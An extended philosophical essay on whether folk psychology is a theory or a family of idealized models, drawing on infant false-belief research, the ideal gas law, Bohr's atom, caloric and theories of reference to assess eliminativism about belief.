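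He and Ian Apperly had used this idea to explain a puzzle about children. In a classic test, a puppet called Maxi leaves chocolate in one cupboard, and while he is away his mother moves it to another. Researchers ask the child where Maxi will look. In the original experiment no three-year-old answered correctly, and children usually start to pass at around four. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, later experimenters who used nonverbal tests reported success at 25, 15 and even 13 months. It is hard to see how a baby could understand false beliefs if a three-year-old doesn't.

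Butterfill and Apperly proposed that the infants use a simpler model, which contains no propositional attitudes. In this *minimal theory of mind*, people encounter objects, roughly by having them in view. A person "registers" an object in the place where she last encountered it. When her action is directed at the object, she goes to that place. Maxi registers the chocolate in the first cupboard, so he will go there. Anyone who uses this model will correctly predict where Maxi goes, without needing the concept of a belief that can be true or false.

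The minimal model should fail when a person's action depends on how they think of an object. Suppose Anna has never met her landlord and doesn't know that he is the man who feeds the pigeons in the yard. She sees this man go into the cellar. According to the minimal model, she registers him in the cellar, so the model predicts that she will go there if she needs her landlord. An interpreter who ascribes beliefs to her will not make this mistake, because Anna doesn't believe that her landlord is in the cellar.

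Butterfill calls such failures signature limits. In the online *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"*, he discusses an experiment by Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues in which younger children failed to track false beliefs about identity. Tadeusz Zawidzki objected that infants might have the full concept of belief but not enough memory or attention to use it in hard cases. Butterfill answered that experimenters can pair two equally demanding tests, only one of which involves beliefs. They can also check that the children understand identity, and there is evidence that 14-month-olds understand enough of it. He added that the evidence wasn't decisive either way.

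Cameron Buckner objected that an infant or an ape could respond to the visible cues that go with registration, such as where someone's eyes are pointing, without any idea of registration itself. He suggested looking at learning, because an animal that keeps learning new cues for the same hidden state must represent more than a fixed list of cues. Butterfill conceded part of the general worry, acknowledging that he and Apperly had been wrong to count any unobserved link between what a person encounters and what she does as a mental state.

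If Butterfill and Apperly are right, adults keep the minimal model after they acquire the concept of belief, and use both. Some evidence comes from an experiment by Ágnes Kovács, Ernő Téglás and Ansgar Endress, in which people pressed a key when an object appeared. As Butterfill describes it, participants' speed depended partly on whether a character in the scene believed the object was there, though this belief was irrelevant to the task. So people seem to keep track of some beliefs even when they don't need to. Jason Low, Katheryn Edwards and Butterfill suspected that participants were preparing for what the character might do, so they predicted that the effect would shrink or disappear if the character was visibly unable to act. They found what Butterfill calls promising evidence of this.

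This result supports the idea that there is more than one process, but it doesn't count against simulation. Infants get better at following other people's goals when experimenters train the infants' own movements, and worse when experimenters restrain them. An interpreter who used only general knowledge about agents would have no reason to get worse when her own movements were restrained.

The evidence from infants has since weakened. In a multi-laboratory study by Tobias Schuwerk and colleagues, 703 adults looked ahead to where an agent would go and took account of whether the agent knew something. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, looked ahead based on the agent's goal but didn't take account of what the agent knew. The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia describes this work as not yet published. Minimal theory of mind was supposed to explain how small children keep track of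 what others have seen, so there may be less to explain than it seemed. But the result doesn't show that adults have only one model.

Butterfill has also come to doubt that psychologists know which model adults use at their most sophisticated. He argues that they can't infer it from Lewis's platitudes, because if everyone shared those, philosophers would disagree much less about what an intention is. They can't infer it from the tests either, since scores on different theory-of-mind tasks don't correlate as they would if the tasks all measured a single ability. Maibom's family of models would lead one to expect this result, but Morton would equally expect it if there were no family at all.

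### The tennis player's explanation

The students and diners in the food-truck experiments walk somewhere to get something, which is the kind of action that beliefs and desires explain best. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in his book *Explaining Our Actions* (2025) that the belief-desire model, as philosophers use it, fails for much of what people do. Carruthers explains in *Which actions?*, a summary of part of the book, that a professional tennis player starts to return a serve before he is conscious of where the ball is going. Afterwards the player may say that he saw heavy top-spin coming to his forehand and decided to drive the ball down the line. If he means that he consciously saw the spin and then decided, he is almost certainly wrong.

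Carruthers makes the same point about habits, the fine movements involved in skilled actions, and many things people do out of emotion, such as turning to run from a sudden threat. He holds that these actions don't result from decisions based on beliefs and desires, though they may look as if they do.

If he is right, a theory that explained all human action by beliefs and desires would be false. A model with a limited range would not be, just as failing for wide swings does not make the small-angle formula for a pendulum false. The tennis player's claim that his return resembled a decision in the model is false, but he may be right that he practises every morning because he wants to win.

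The comparison with the pendulum isn't perfect, because a physicist can calculate how large the swing can get before the formula becomes too inaccurate. Carruthers points out that people readily interpret even these actions in light of the agent's goals and values as soon as they notice them, and so don't realize how common such actions are. If so, people are poor judges of where the model stops working, which is a problem for Maibom, who treats knowing when to apply a model as part of folk psychology. The mistake may not matter much for prediction, since spectators who think the player chose his stroke will still expect him to hit the ball back. It matters more when a jury is deciding whether a frightened man chose to hit somebody.

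Carruthers also criticizes the belief-desire model as an account of decisions, though he thinks it gets much right about them. When people consider doing something, they imagine the outcome and feel some pleasure or displeasure at it, and Carruthers argues in *Pleasure and Desire* that this feeling is part of the desire. Since pleasure comes in amounts and isn't a proposition, he concludes that desires are not propositional attitudes. In *Belief and Knowledge* he argues that memories of events and memories of facts are different kinds of belief, and partly depend on different brain networks. He also thinks that a juror who makes up her mind that the defendant is guilty has often formed an intention to think and act as if he were guilty, rather than a belief.

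If Carruthers is right about desire, Fodor was wrong about what goes on in Anna when she wants to know who is at the door. But a neighbour can say that Anna wants to know, and expect her to look, without claiming anything about whether pleasure is part of the desire. So these arguments count more against strong construals of the model than against the model itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia raises another problem. Carruthers assumes that the theory at the core of folk psychology is innate and common to the whole species, and that a small group of English-speaking philosophers has correctly written it down. It is odd, then, that only those philosophers have managed to do so. If they have instead produced their own version of the ordinary model, as Godfrey-Smith suspects philosophers of action often do, some of the errors Carruthers finds may belong only to their version.

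### Fitting a model and using one

Baker and colleagues built a program that models the observer, and the program contains a model of the student. Their results show how well people's ratings match the program's. More evidence is needed to show that the participants themselves used a model of the student. Inferring this from the match alone commits Slors's model-model fallacy.

Baker and colleagues' program considers every combination of beliefs and desires at once, but they don't claim that people do. They suggest that an observer might first assume the student has no particular expectations, work out what he wants, and then work out what he must have believed. They also suggest that a network like those used in computer vision could learn to give quick, approximate answers in routine cases. Someone with such a network in her head might match the program's ratings without imagining a student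 or planning anything.

Butterfill makes the same distinction more generally, separating the question of which model describes a person's successes and mistakes from the question of how that model relates to the process inside her. She may represent the model, or the process may work within limits that the model describes. Babies seem to treat objects as holding together and not acting on each other at a distance, but they needn't represent either principle to do so.

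Some of the evidence does bear on whether people use models to interpret one another. Participants in the second food-cart experiment answered questions about carts, not minds, yet the program that gave the agent beliefs and wishes still predicted their answers better than the alternatives. The children who said that the doll would think "red" were applying an assumption about ignorance that did not help them. Neither result proves that anyone constructs an imaginary person, but a list of learned cues would have to be long and rather odd to produce both.

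The clearest cases are those in which people reason aloud. Two jurors who disagree about whether a defendant was frightened propose a profile of him, work out what a man like that would have done, compare this with the evidence and change the profile. They can state the profile and say why they changed it, so a researcher doesn't have to infer that they are using a model. Slors's warning doesn't rule out such cases. He thinks that talk of beliefs and desires works as a model, but that people mostly use it afterwards to make sense of reactions they arrived at in some other way.

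He thinks the tennis player's explanation is typical. On his view, the driver who brakes when the car ahead drifts left is probably not thinking about the other driver's wishes at all, though she may mention them if her passenger asks why she slowed down.

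## Whether an idealized model can be discarded

Suppose that Anna's neighbours do use a model when they talk about what she wants and believes. An eliminativist who tells them that there are no beliefs then seems to have nothing to refute, because nobody can refute an imaginary Anna. Godfrey-Smith doesn't set out the reasoning in steps, but his answer that folk psychology is committed to "Nothing" suggests an argument like this:

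1. Folk psychology is a model.
2. A model makes no claim about any target.
3. Only something that makes a claim can be false.
4. To eliminate beliefs, as chemists eliminated phlogiston, one has to show that folk psychology is false.
5. So nobody can eliminate beliefs in that way.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. But the argument seems suspect, because the same reasoning would have protected phlogiston from being discarded if chemists had used it as a model.

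### The premises one at a time

The evidence that folk psychology is a model is fairly good for jurors who reason aloud and weaker for quick reactions. *The Rise of Simulation Theory*, a post on the Brains blog, suggests a different problem, that Godfrey-Smith has no stable position of his own, because his models begin to look like simulations when he explains how folk psychology differs from a theory. But he doesn't need a position separate from both theory-theory and simulation theory. He places the basic form of his view within theory-theory and is happy to mix it with simulation. His argument requires only that working out what an imaginary Anna would do is a separate step from claiming that the real Anna is like her, and a neighbour who simulates Anna has to take both steps too.

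Hartner (2016), in *Folk Psychology Revisited*, points out that philosophers often fail to separate how ordinary people interpret one another from the theory of mind a philosopher could build out of ordinary talk. An eliminativist who cares only about the philosopher's theory can agree that Anna's neighbours use a model and still argue that Fodor's theory of belief is false. That conclusion would affect the neighbours only if they meant by "belief" what Fodor meant.

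Hartner also thinks that Maibom too readily takes people's use of words like "belief" as evidence that they have the concepts. People often use phrases they don't fully understand, as when they say "Old-timer's Disease" for Alzheimer's. This is a fair complaint about the evidence, but it counts equally against laws and models, since someone who only repeated the words would have neither.

The premise that a model makes no claim about any target is true only until somebody applies the model. If a neighbour says that Anna thinks the landlord is at the door, he is making a claim about Anna, and he is wrong if she slept through the knock. Godfrey-Smith holds that many everyday ascriptions have no definite truth conditions, but he doesn't say this of all of them, and even a vague remark can be clearly wrong.

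The point that only claims can be false is hard to dispute, but it does little to show that folk psychology can't be discarded. Cooks throw away bad recipes even though recipes make no claims.

The weakest premise is that elimination requires showing that folk psychology is false. An eliminativist might want people to stop using the model, and for that he needs a better one. Or he might want to convince people that there are no beliefs, and for that he has to show that nothing in people is enough like the beliefs in the model. This is a claim about people, which can be true or false whatever we say about models. Scientists have often stopped using a model without denying that its elements exist, and have sometimes kept using one while denying that they do.

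### Pressure in a bottle

There are at least four ways of giving up a model:

- People stop using it for a particular target, because that target is too unlike the model.
- They stop using it for a particular purpose, because it isn't accurate or detailed enough.
- They stop using it for every purpose, because something else is always better.
- They keep calculating with it but deny that its elements exist.

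The ideal gas illustrates how someone can give up a model for a target or a purpose. It is an imaginary gas whose molecules take up no room and don't attract one another. If *n* moles of it fill *V* litres at a temperature of *T* kelvins, its pressure in atmospheres is *nRT*/*V*, where *R* is about 0.0821. Suppose someone puts one mole of carbon dioxide, which is 44 grams, into a one-litre bottle at 300 K, a warm room. The ideal gas law gives

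*P* = 0.0821 × 300 / 1 = 24.6 atmospheres

In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals corrected both idealizations. He subtracted from the volume the room that the molecules take up, *b* litres per mole, and subtracted from the pressure a term for their attraction, which depends on a constant *a*. For carbon dioxide *b* is about 0.0427 and *a* is about 3.59, so for one mole

*P* = *RT*/(*V* − *b*) − *a*/*V*² = 24.6/0.957 − 3.59 = 22.1 atmospheres

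The ideal gas law gives a pressure about 11 per cent higher than van der Waals's figure, which is much closer to what a gauge would show.

Many people should still use the ideal gas law. An engineer who wants to know whether a bottle built for 100 atmospheres will hold this much gas needs nothing more accurate. Neither does a chemist who works near atmospheric pressure, because the pressures from the two equations differ by less than half a per cent when the same mole fills 24.6 litres. Somebody who doesn't know which gas is in the bottle can't use van der Waals's equation, since *a* and *b* differ from gas to gas. But a supplier who reads 22.1 atmospheres on the gauge and wants to know how much carbon dioxide is left should not use the ideal gas law, because she would calculate about 0.9 of a mole when the bottle holds a whole one.

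The supplier has stopped using the ideal gas law for compressed carbon dioxide, at least when she takes stock of it, but that gives her no reason to conclude that molecules don't exist.

People have given up folk psychology for some targets and purposes in much the same way. Churchland's evidence against folk psychology included the fact that people no longer explain the wind and the sea by their anger. On the model view, people stopped applying a model to two targets that it fitted badly and went on applying it to one another. This would be more worrying if they were also finding it less useful for one another, but Churchland's complaint was that it had hardly changed since Sophocles. People also set folk psychology aside for some purposes. A neurologist looks for the cause of a patient's tremor without asking about his goals, but she still uses folk psychology when she asks whether he wants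 treatment.

### Epicycles, orbits and caloric

People have given up Ptolemy's model of the planets for almost every purpose. In the second century Ptolemy described each planet as moving on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre moved along a larger circle around the Earth. Astronomers used versions of this model to predict the positions of the planets for some fourteen centuries. The theory of gravity now gives better predictions, and only historians have much reason to calculate with epicycles. But the astronomers who gave up the epicycles still believed that the planets existed.

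Churchland listed the idea that the sphere of the heavens turns daily among the common-sense theories that are now clearly false. But a sailor who works out her position from the stars still imagines them on a sphere that turns around the Earth once in about 23 hours and 56 minutes. This makes the calculation easier, and she doesn't need to know how far away the stars are. So people still use Churchland's example as a model, even though it is false as a theory of the heavens.

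Niels Bohr's atom is a model that physicists still calculate with, although they deny that one of its elements exists. In 1913 Bohr described a hydrogen atom whose electron circles the nucleus in one of a series of permitted orbits. In the *n*th orbit the electron has an energy of −13.6/*n*² electronvolts. When it drops from the third orbit to the second, the atom gives off

13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) = 1.89 electronvolts

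as red light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres, which is what physicists observe. But the model fails for helium, which has only one more electron, and quantum mechanics replaced it in the 1920s. Physicists no longer think that electrons travel in orbits, though they still think that there are electrons. They can also still use Bohr's formula for hydrogen, because quantum mechanics yields the same energies to a very good approximation.

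The central element of the caloric model turned out not to exist. Many eighteenth-century chemists, including Lavoisier, thought that heat was a weightless fluid, caloric, that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones and could not be created or destroyed. The model correctly predicts that mixing a litre of water at 80 degrees with a litre at 20 degrees gives water at about 50 degrees. In 1798 Count Rumford, who had been supervising the boring of cannon, reported that friction produced heat for as long as the boring went on, which would be impossible if heat came from a limited stock of fluid. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat. Physicists concluded that there was no such fluid, but they still calculate the temperature of the mixed water in the same way. An engineer calculating how fast heat leaks through a wall also treats it as something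 that flows through without being lost.

The argument from models gives the wrong result for caloric. The calculations can still be used without positing a fluid, but physicists were right to conclude that there is no such fluid. So a model's usefulness doesn't show that its elements exist. An eliminativist can say that beliefs are like caloric, and philosophers who regard talk of beliefs as a useful fiction say something close to this.

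Electrons survived the end of Bohr's model because something in atoms does most of what Bohr's electrons did. It has the same charge and mass, and atoms give off light when it loses energy. Caloric did not survive, because nothing does the most important thing it was supposed to do, which was to stay constant in quantity. If beliefs are more like electrons than like caloric, something in Anna must do enough of what the beliefs in the model do. The argument from models can't show whether anything does, because that depends on facts about Anna.

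### Looking inside the machine

The eliminativist can therefore agree that a model is neither true nor false but still dispute the claims people make when they apply it. Giere calls these claims theoretical hypotheses.

Godfrey-Smith illustrates the question in *Reduction in Real Life* with a machine that sells Coke for 15 cents and accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins. We can describe the machine with a table of three inner states. In state 1 it has received no money. A 5-cent coin takes it to state 2 and another takes it to state 3, while a 10-cent coin takes it straight from state 1 to state 3. In state 3, another 5 cents gets the customer a Coke and returns the machine to state 1.

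Suppose a mechanic opens the machine and finds that two 5-cent coins push down one lever and a 10-cent coin pushes down another, and that the two levers have nothing in common except their effects. The table still predicts every sale correctly, so anyone who used it only to summarize what the machine does has no reason to change it. But anyone who thought the machine had a single inner part or condition corresponding to state 3 was wrong.

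Anna could come to believe that the landlord is at the door by hearing his voice or by reading a note from a neighbour. If neuroscientists found nothing in common between her brain states in the two cases, they would refute the hypothesis that the belief is a single inner state that different kinds of evidence can produce, but not the hypothesis that she will keep quiet in both cases.

Godfrey-Smith accepts this kind of test. On Lewis's approach, as he reads it, we describe a system by the roles its inner states play and then look for the states that fill them. If nothing among the system's ordinary parts and their states fills a role, even approximately, we should stop describing the system in terms of that role. Folk psychology could still be useful as a model, but he thinks we should expect a literally correct account of how mental processes cause what people do to describe mechanisms.

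Godfrey-Smith criticizes functionalists who want to avoid the test. They say that beliefs and desires are separate states that interact to cause action, but also that we needn't find separate parts of the brain corresponding to them. He thinks people can say both things, but not about the same states at the same time. He draws on an argument that David Chalmers published in 1996. Suppose a system counts as having a certain set of interacting inner states whenever its physical states can be paired with them in the right way. Chalmers showed that almost any system would then qualify if it had the right inputs and outputs, a record of its past inputs, and something like a dial that could be set to different positions. Saying that a system has those inner states would tell us little more than how it behaves. To say more, we need a further requirement, such as that the states involve distinct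 parts of the system.

The eliminativist can still argue that people's hypotheses are false, but now has several to refute. Evidence that people's minds work like the networks of Ramsey, Stich and Garon would count against separately stored beliefs, but not against the weaker hypothesis, close to Jackson and Pettit's, that something in Anna does roughly the job of a belief. To conclude that there are no beliefs, the eliminativist must also show that the weaker hypothesis is false, or that it is too weak to count as saying that people have beliefs.

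### If the models are a theory after all

Maibom developed the model account to "flesh out" theory-theory, as Hartner notes. On her version, the eliminativist can say that folk psychology is a theory, so he has something to refute. If the hypotheses people form with her models are part of the theory, then it includes claims, and some or all of them can be false.

So the argument from models fails to show that folk psychology cannot be false. But if folk psychology is a family of models, it is harder to show that it is largely false than if it consisted of a few laws like Churchland's. The eliminativist would have to show that most of the hypotheses people rely on fail in the respects that matter to those people. The customer who expects the waiter to bring her fish and the driver who expects the car ahead to slow down are usually right, and their hypotheses are modest and don't depend on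 what beliefs are made of. The eliminativist has a better chance against the jurors' hypothesis that a particular fear caused the defendant to fire, because that is a claim about what went on inside him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another demand that applies to folk psychology if it is a theory of any kind. Philosophers such as Dominic Murphy and Philip Gerrans have argued that it can't remain a serious competitor unless it is open to revision and incorporates discoveries from the sciences of the mind. This demand is reasonable for a theory that competes with scientific ones, but less reasonable for a model. Physicists kept using the ideal gas law, unrevised, alongside the newer models they developed with quantum mechanics. If people use folk psychology in the same way, its failure to incorporate neuroscience isn't a defect. But anyone who says this must also give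 up the idea that folk psychology competes with neuroscience to explain how the mind works.

### Churchland's prototypes

Churchland later gave up the idea that people's theories consist of laws or of anything like sentences. His 1989 book *A Neurocomputational Perspective* treats a person's theory as something that a network in her brain has learned. One of his examples is a network that learns to distinguish mines from rocks on the seabed by their sonar echoes, without being given a definition of either. After training, echoes from mines produce patterns of activity in the network's hidden units that lie close to one typical pattern, and echoes from rocks produce patterns close to another. Churchland called these typical patterns prototypes. On his account, people understand something when it activates a prototype that carries a lot of information, so that they recognize an unfamiliar case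 as one of a familiar kind.

In *Brainwork*, a review of the book, McCauley (2013) says that many of Churchland's discussions depend on this account. He also finds that Churchland relaxed his eliminativism at various points and seems to accept that felt qualities, such as the look of red, are identical with states of the brain. But Churchland remained unsympathetic to folk psychology. He hoped people would learn to describe themselves and one another in the terms of a finished neuroscience instead of talking about beliefs and desires, even in everyday life.

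The prototype account answers Maibom's point that ordinary people can't state useful laws about the mind, because someone can learn prototypes without knowing any laws. A neighbour who expects Anna to turn off her light and keep quiet when she is frightened may have learned a prototype of fear from many frightened people. If so, a better prototype could replace the neighbour's without anyone having to refute a sentence.

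But a prototype, like an idealized model, fits a particular case well or badly and is neither true nor false until somebody applies it. This is a problem for eliminativism because Churchland can't simply say that the prototypes of folk psychology are false. He has to say that there are or will be better ones, and which are better depends on their purpose. Neurologists already have better prototypes for tremors, but nobody yet has a better one for predicting whether Anna will open her door. A better prototype also wouldn't by itself show that there are no beliefs, just as van der Waals's equation didn't show that there are no molecules.

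Godfrey-Smith gives a reason to doubt that neuroscience will supply a better model for every purpose. He takes it from John Dupré, who argues that successful reductionist research in biology usually explains how complex systems work without predicting in detail what they will do next. Biologists know a great deal about the molecular workings of photosynthesis and the signals between nerve cells. But a complete molecular description of an organism would be far too complicated to use for predicting its behaviour, so biologists use a higher-level framework for that. Godfrey-Smith warns against pushing this too far, since people who know how a system works can also make some predictions about it. But if neuroscience develops like molecular biology, it may explain how Anna recognizes the landlord's voice and still leave her neighbours to predict her behaviour much as they do now.

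Churchland could reply that nobody knows what a finished neuroscience will be able to do. That is true, but it leaves the replacement of folk psychology a forecast, as it was in 1981. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people may also be unable to give up folk psychology even if it is a bad theory, because they may be predisposed to acquire it and find it too useful in daily life. People convinced that there are no beliefs would then go on ascribing them, much as people who know the Earth turns still see the sun rise, but this wouldn't make folk psychology any truer.

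### Talking about something and being wrong about it

Even if the eliminativist shows that folk psychology is a theory and that it is largely false, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. Stephen Stich, who argued for the eliminativist conclusion in 1983, later came to see this.

According to a review of *Stich and His Critics*, a collection of essays on Stich's work, he argued in effect that "belief" refers to nothing because so many of our beliefs about beliefs are false. He tacitly assumed that a word refers to whatever fits the descriptions people associate with it. William Lycan and others objected that this is only one account of reference. On accounts like Hilary Putnam's, people can refer to something while being largely mistaken about it.

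For centuries educated Europeans wrongly thought that water was an element, but they were still talking about water, because they used the word for the stuff in rivers and wells, whatever it turned out to be. Even phlogiston is a less clear case than eliminativists suggest. In 1774 Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury, collected the gas that came off and found that a candle burned very brightly in it. He called the gas "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston. On the account Stich had assumed, the phrase probably refers to nothing, because no gas fits Priestley's description. On an account like Putnam's, Priestley was talking about oxygen, because that was the gas he had collected.

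The same choice arises for belief. People learn the word "believes" in dealing with other people, and they may be badly wrong about what it refers to. If it refers only to something that is separately stored, has a content and causes actions, it may refer to nothing, but if it refers to whatever in people plays a part when they act on information, it very probably refers to something.

Stich acknowledged the objection in *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), but he argued that there is no single correct account of reference, rather than concluding that Putnam's was right and that beliefs exist. On this view, neither side can settle whether there are beliefs by starting from a theory of reference, since the answer depends on which theory one starts from. Jackson's *Eliminativism and the Theory of Reference* (2009) discusses Stich's response, which is to reject the step that makes the debate about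 beliefs depend on the theory of reference. We can ask whether there are beliefs, as we can ask whether there is water on Mars, without first deciding how words refer.

This removes a bad argument, but it leaves open how to answer the question. A geologist who looks for water on Mars knows what would count as finding it, but a psychologist who looks for beliefs in Anna needs to know how similar something must be to the beliefs in the model, and in which respects. On Giere's account, users of a model have to specify this themselves when they form a hypothesis.

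Stich's point also changes what the argument from models can achieve. Its defenders wanted to block the inference from "folk psychology is false" to "there are no beliefs". But that inference is invalid even if folk psychology is a theory, so someone who thinks it consists of false laws can still hold that there are beliefs. And the case of caloric shows that people can have good grounds for denying that something exists while still using the model it belongs to.

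### What cognitive science keeps

Godfrey-Smith thinks that philosophers who ask whether cognitive science will vindicate or undermine folk psychology have misunderstood how sciences use older models. Much of cognitive science is model-building, and folk psychology gives cognitive scientists a starting point and structural ideas. Like other scientists, they look in the earlier model for features they can use in later ones. They can keep some parts, alter others and drop the rest.

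Godfrey-Smith's main example is the philosopher Kim Sterelny's work on how desire evolved. Many animals seem able to get by with simple drives. A thirsty animal can look for water without representing water as its goal. Sterelny therefore asks why any animal evolved the ability to represent its goals. According to Godfrey-Smith, Sterelny keeps only the contrast between states that represent how things are and states that represent what the animal wants, and ignores nearly everything else in the ordinary idea of desire.

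Researchers could treat belief in the same way. They might model a person's information as a single interconnected whole instead of dividing it into separate propositions that the person believes. Some of this information might be available only for certain tasks, so that a person can use it to catch a ball but not to answer a question. Researchers might also reject ordinary logic and probability theory as accounts of how people reason. Their model could still distinguish structures that carry information from structures that express goals.

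Godfrey-Smith says it is a mistake to ask whether a new model vindicates or undermines folk psychology. One reason is that neither model makes a claim by itself. The more important reason is that the two models resemble each other partially but not trivially. He thinks scientists will keep or drop the words "belief" and "desire" for various reasons, many of them practical. A psychologist who wants to emphasize what her model shares with the ordinary one will keep the words, and one who wants to emphasize the differences may introduce new ones.

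This seems right about how scientists choose words, but the eliminativist can still ask how much of the old model is left. If only the contrast between information and goals remains, that is too little to vindicate much. A thermostat has a reading and a setting, and few people would call it a believer. Jurors who ask whether a defendant feared for his life need much more, because they want to know what he thought the danger was and whether his fear explains why he fired. A new model could resemble the old one enough to make sense of Sterelny's animals and still lack what the jurors need. So it can be sensible to ask whether a new model vindicates folk psychology, as long as the person asking says which part of folk psychology, and which use of it, she means.

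### When "belief" becomes a scientific term

Psychologists already use words such as "believe", "expect" and "intend" in their theories. In 2012 the psychologist Derek Penn complained that most researchers who study whether animals understand other minds are doing "comparative folk psychology". They say, for example, that chimpanzees know what others in their group know, without describing the computations or nerve cells involved. If Penn is right, a successful attack on folk psychology would also count against much of this research.

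Hochstein disagrees in *When does ‘Folk Psychology’ Count as Folk Psychological?* He counts a use of a mental term as scientific if scientific theories and experiments inform it, and as folk-psychological otherwise. It doesn't matter whether the term comes from everyday language, whether the theory that contains it is true, or whether scientists could manage without it.

Hochstein compares mental terms with "time" and "space", which people used long before there was a science of physics. In everyday life people assume that two events either happen at the same time or don't, and physicists have learned that this assumption fails. They kept the word "time" but changed what they inferred from it. Hochstein thinks that psychologists have done the same with belief. His example is the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed in the 1980s. It predicts what people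 will do from their beliefs and intentions, but also from social norms, their circumstances, and how much control they think they have over their actions. Hochstein says that most people ignore cultural and environmental factors when they explain each other's behaviour. If Maibom is right about social models, this is an exaggeration, because the customer in the restaurant relies heavily on norms and roles. But Ajzen's theory, unlike the customer's expectations, relies on experiments.

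Hochstein also argues that a false theory needn't be a folk theory. Newtonian mechanics didn't become folk physics when physicists found better theories. Nor does a scientific model have to pick out the basic kinds of thing in a system. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulse that travels along the giant nerve fibre of a squid. The equations describe how the current changes over time without specifying what the molecules are doing, and Hodgkin and Huxley said that very different equations might have done equally well. They won a Nobel Prize for this work. Since replaceable equations can be good science, Hochstein argues, psychologists' use of "belief" isn't unscientific just because they could replace it.

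He is concerned that neuroscientists will ignore useful results because of the words psychologists used to report them. Most of what psychologists know about the gambler's fallacy, for instance, comes from studies that describe what people believe or expect about the next toss or spin. Any account of the brain's part in such judgements has to explain these mistakes. Similarly, a researcher might say that a frog believes any small dark thing that darts past is food. This may be a poor description of the frog's mind, but neuroscientists can learn from it what the frog responds to and under what conditions, which they need to know to work out how its visual system produces these responses.

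Hochstein's test can show whether a use of "belief" is scientific, but not whether beliefs exist. Chemists who weighed metals before and after heating them used "phlogiston" scientifically by his standard, even though phlogiston doesn't exist. Hochstein accepts this limit and says his argument doesn't imply that neuroscience will vindicate propositional attitudes. But the argument does mean that an eliminativist who refutes the neighbours' idea of belief hasn't also refuted Ajzen's, and that psychologists' good predictions with Ajzen's idea don't show that the neighbours are right.

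## Whether belief ascriptions are true and whether beliefs exist

When a neighbour says that Anna believes the café is closed, he seems to say something true or false about her. Godfrey-Smith thinks that many such remarks have no definite truth conditions, meaning that nothing settles exactly what the person would have to be like for the remark to be true. The neighbour has applied the folk-psychological model to Anna, but he may not have decided which version he is using or how he construes it. This is a serious drawback of the model view, because people contradict such remarks, draw conclusions from them, and send one another to prison on the basis of them.

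On his view, the philosophers who changed how they interpreted believers when Frank Jackson mentioned animal belief could do so because the word "believes" had not committed them to either a demanding or a relaxed interpretation.

### One meaning and several uses

The philosopher Daniel Stoljar objected to an earlier version of the account on the grounds that people can use a sentence in many ways without changing its meaning. A guest who says "It's cold in here" may be reporting the temperature or asking someone to shut the window, but the sentence is true in the same circumstances either way. "Believes" could similarly have one fixed meaning and many uses. Godfrey-Smith accepts that this is a separate option and that it comes in two forms.

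If the demanding standard is the real one, "The dog believes there's a cat in the tree" is false, and Stoljar's ally has to explain why people find the sentence so useful and hardly anyone objects to it. Perhaps they say it the way they say that the sun rises. If the standard is low, and the dog only has to act roughly as a believer would, the sentence is true. Stoljar's ally then has to explain why people expect so much more of a believer in a courtroom or a philosophy seminar. Perhaps people there are asking a further question, such as whether the person was reasonable.

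One could look at how people respond when challenged. A man who says it's three o'clock will usually concede, if pressed, that it is two minutes to. If dog owners gave way as easily when asked whether the dog really believes it, this would suggest that the standard for belief is high and that they had been speaking loosely. Some owners would probably give way and others would insist. Godfrey-Smith would expect this split if nothing had settled the standard, but so would anyone who thinks the owners simply disagree about dogs. He claims only that his option deserves consideration because it takes the variety of use at face value.

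### Outside the café

Suppose Anna is standing outside a café at half past eight in the morning. The lights are off, and two neighbours are watching her. One says Anna believes the café is closed, and the other says she doesn't.

Suppose two neighbours are watching a woman outside a café. If one expects her to walk away and the other expects her to try the door, they will soon know who was right. But they could agree about everything she will do and still describe her differently, one saying that she believes the café is closed and the other that she only suspects it. On Godfrey-Smith's account, they may be using different versions of the folk-psychological model, one with plain belief and one with degrees of belief. In that case they aren't contradicting each other, although they think they are. This is odd but not absurd, since two people can also argue about whether a man is bald when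 they agree about every hair on his head.

"If she believes the café is closed, she will leave" is a harder case. Someone who says this hasn't ascribed the belief to Anna, so the sentence can't get its meaning from an act of applying the model to her. In the 1960s, the philosopher Peter Geach raised a similar problem for the view that to call an act wrong is to condemn it rather than describe it, because someone who says "If lying is wrong, I'll stop" hasn't condemned lying.

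Godfrey-Smith's position is better than theirs, because he doesn't deny that ascriptions describe people. He says only that it is often indefinite what they describe, and a conditional can be true even when its "if" clause is indefinite. Kit Fine proposed in 1975 that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. Believing that the café is closed may be just a disposition to act as if it were, or it may be a separately stored state that causes such actions. The conditional "If Anna believes the café is closed and only wants a coffee, she will leave" is true on either reading, so it is true on Fine's proposal.

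People can go wrong when they reason from the conditional. The neighbour accepts it because he counts someone as a believer only if they are ready to act on the belief. He then hears Anna mutter "It's closed, I suppose", takes this as proof that she believes it, and wrongly concludes that she will leave. His argument looked valid, but he had changed his standard for belief halfway through. People who reason about one another have to keep their construal steady, which is difficult if, as Godfrey-Smith thinks, they often don't have one.

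Suppose next that Anna swears in court that the café was closed at half past eight, when in fact the owner was serving coffee by candlelight at the back during a power cut. In English law, a witness who wilfully makes such a false statement commits perjury only if she knew that it was false or didn't believe that it was true. If Anna had drunk a coffee there herself and the owner had paid her to deny it, she is guilty however we interpret "believe". But perhaps she half noticed the candles and thought no more about them. Whether she believed the café was closed may then depend on what "believe" means, but the jury can't give that as its verdict.

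Godfrey-Smith expects people in a courtroom to adopt a strong construal, which would make the jurors' question more definite than the neighbours' was, though it may still have no answer. The jurors would probably acquit Anna, since they have to be sure before they convict. But a juror who acquits because he can't be sure what she believed assumes that there is a fact about what she believed, and on Godfrey-Smith's view that assumption may be false.

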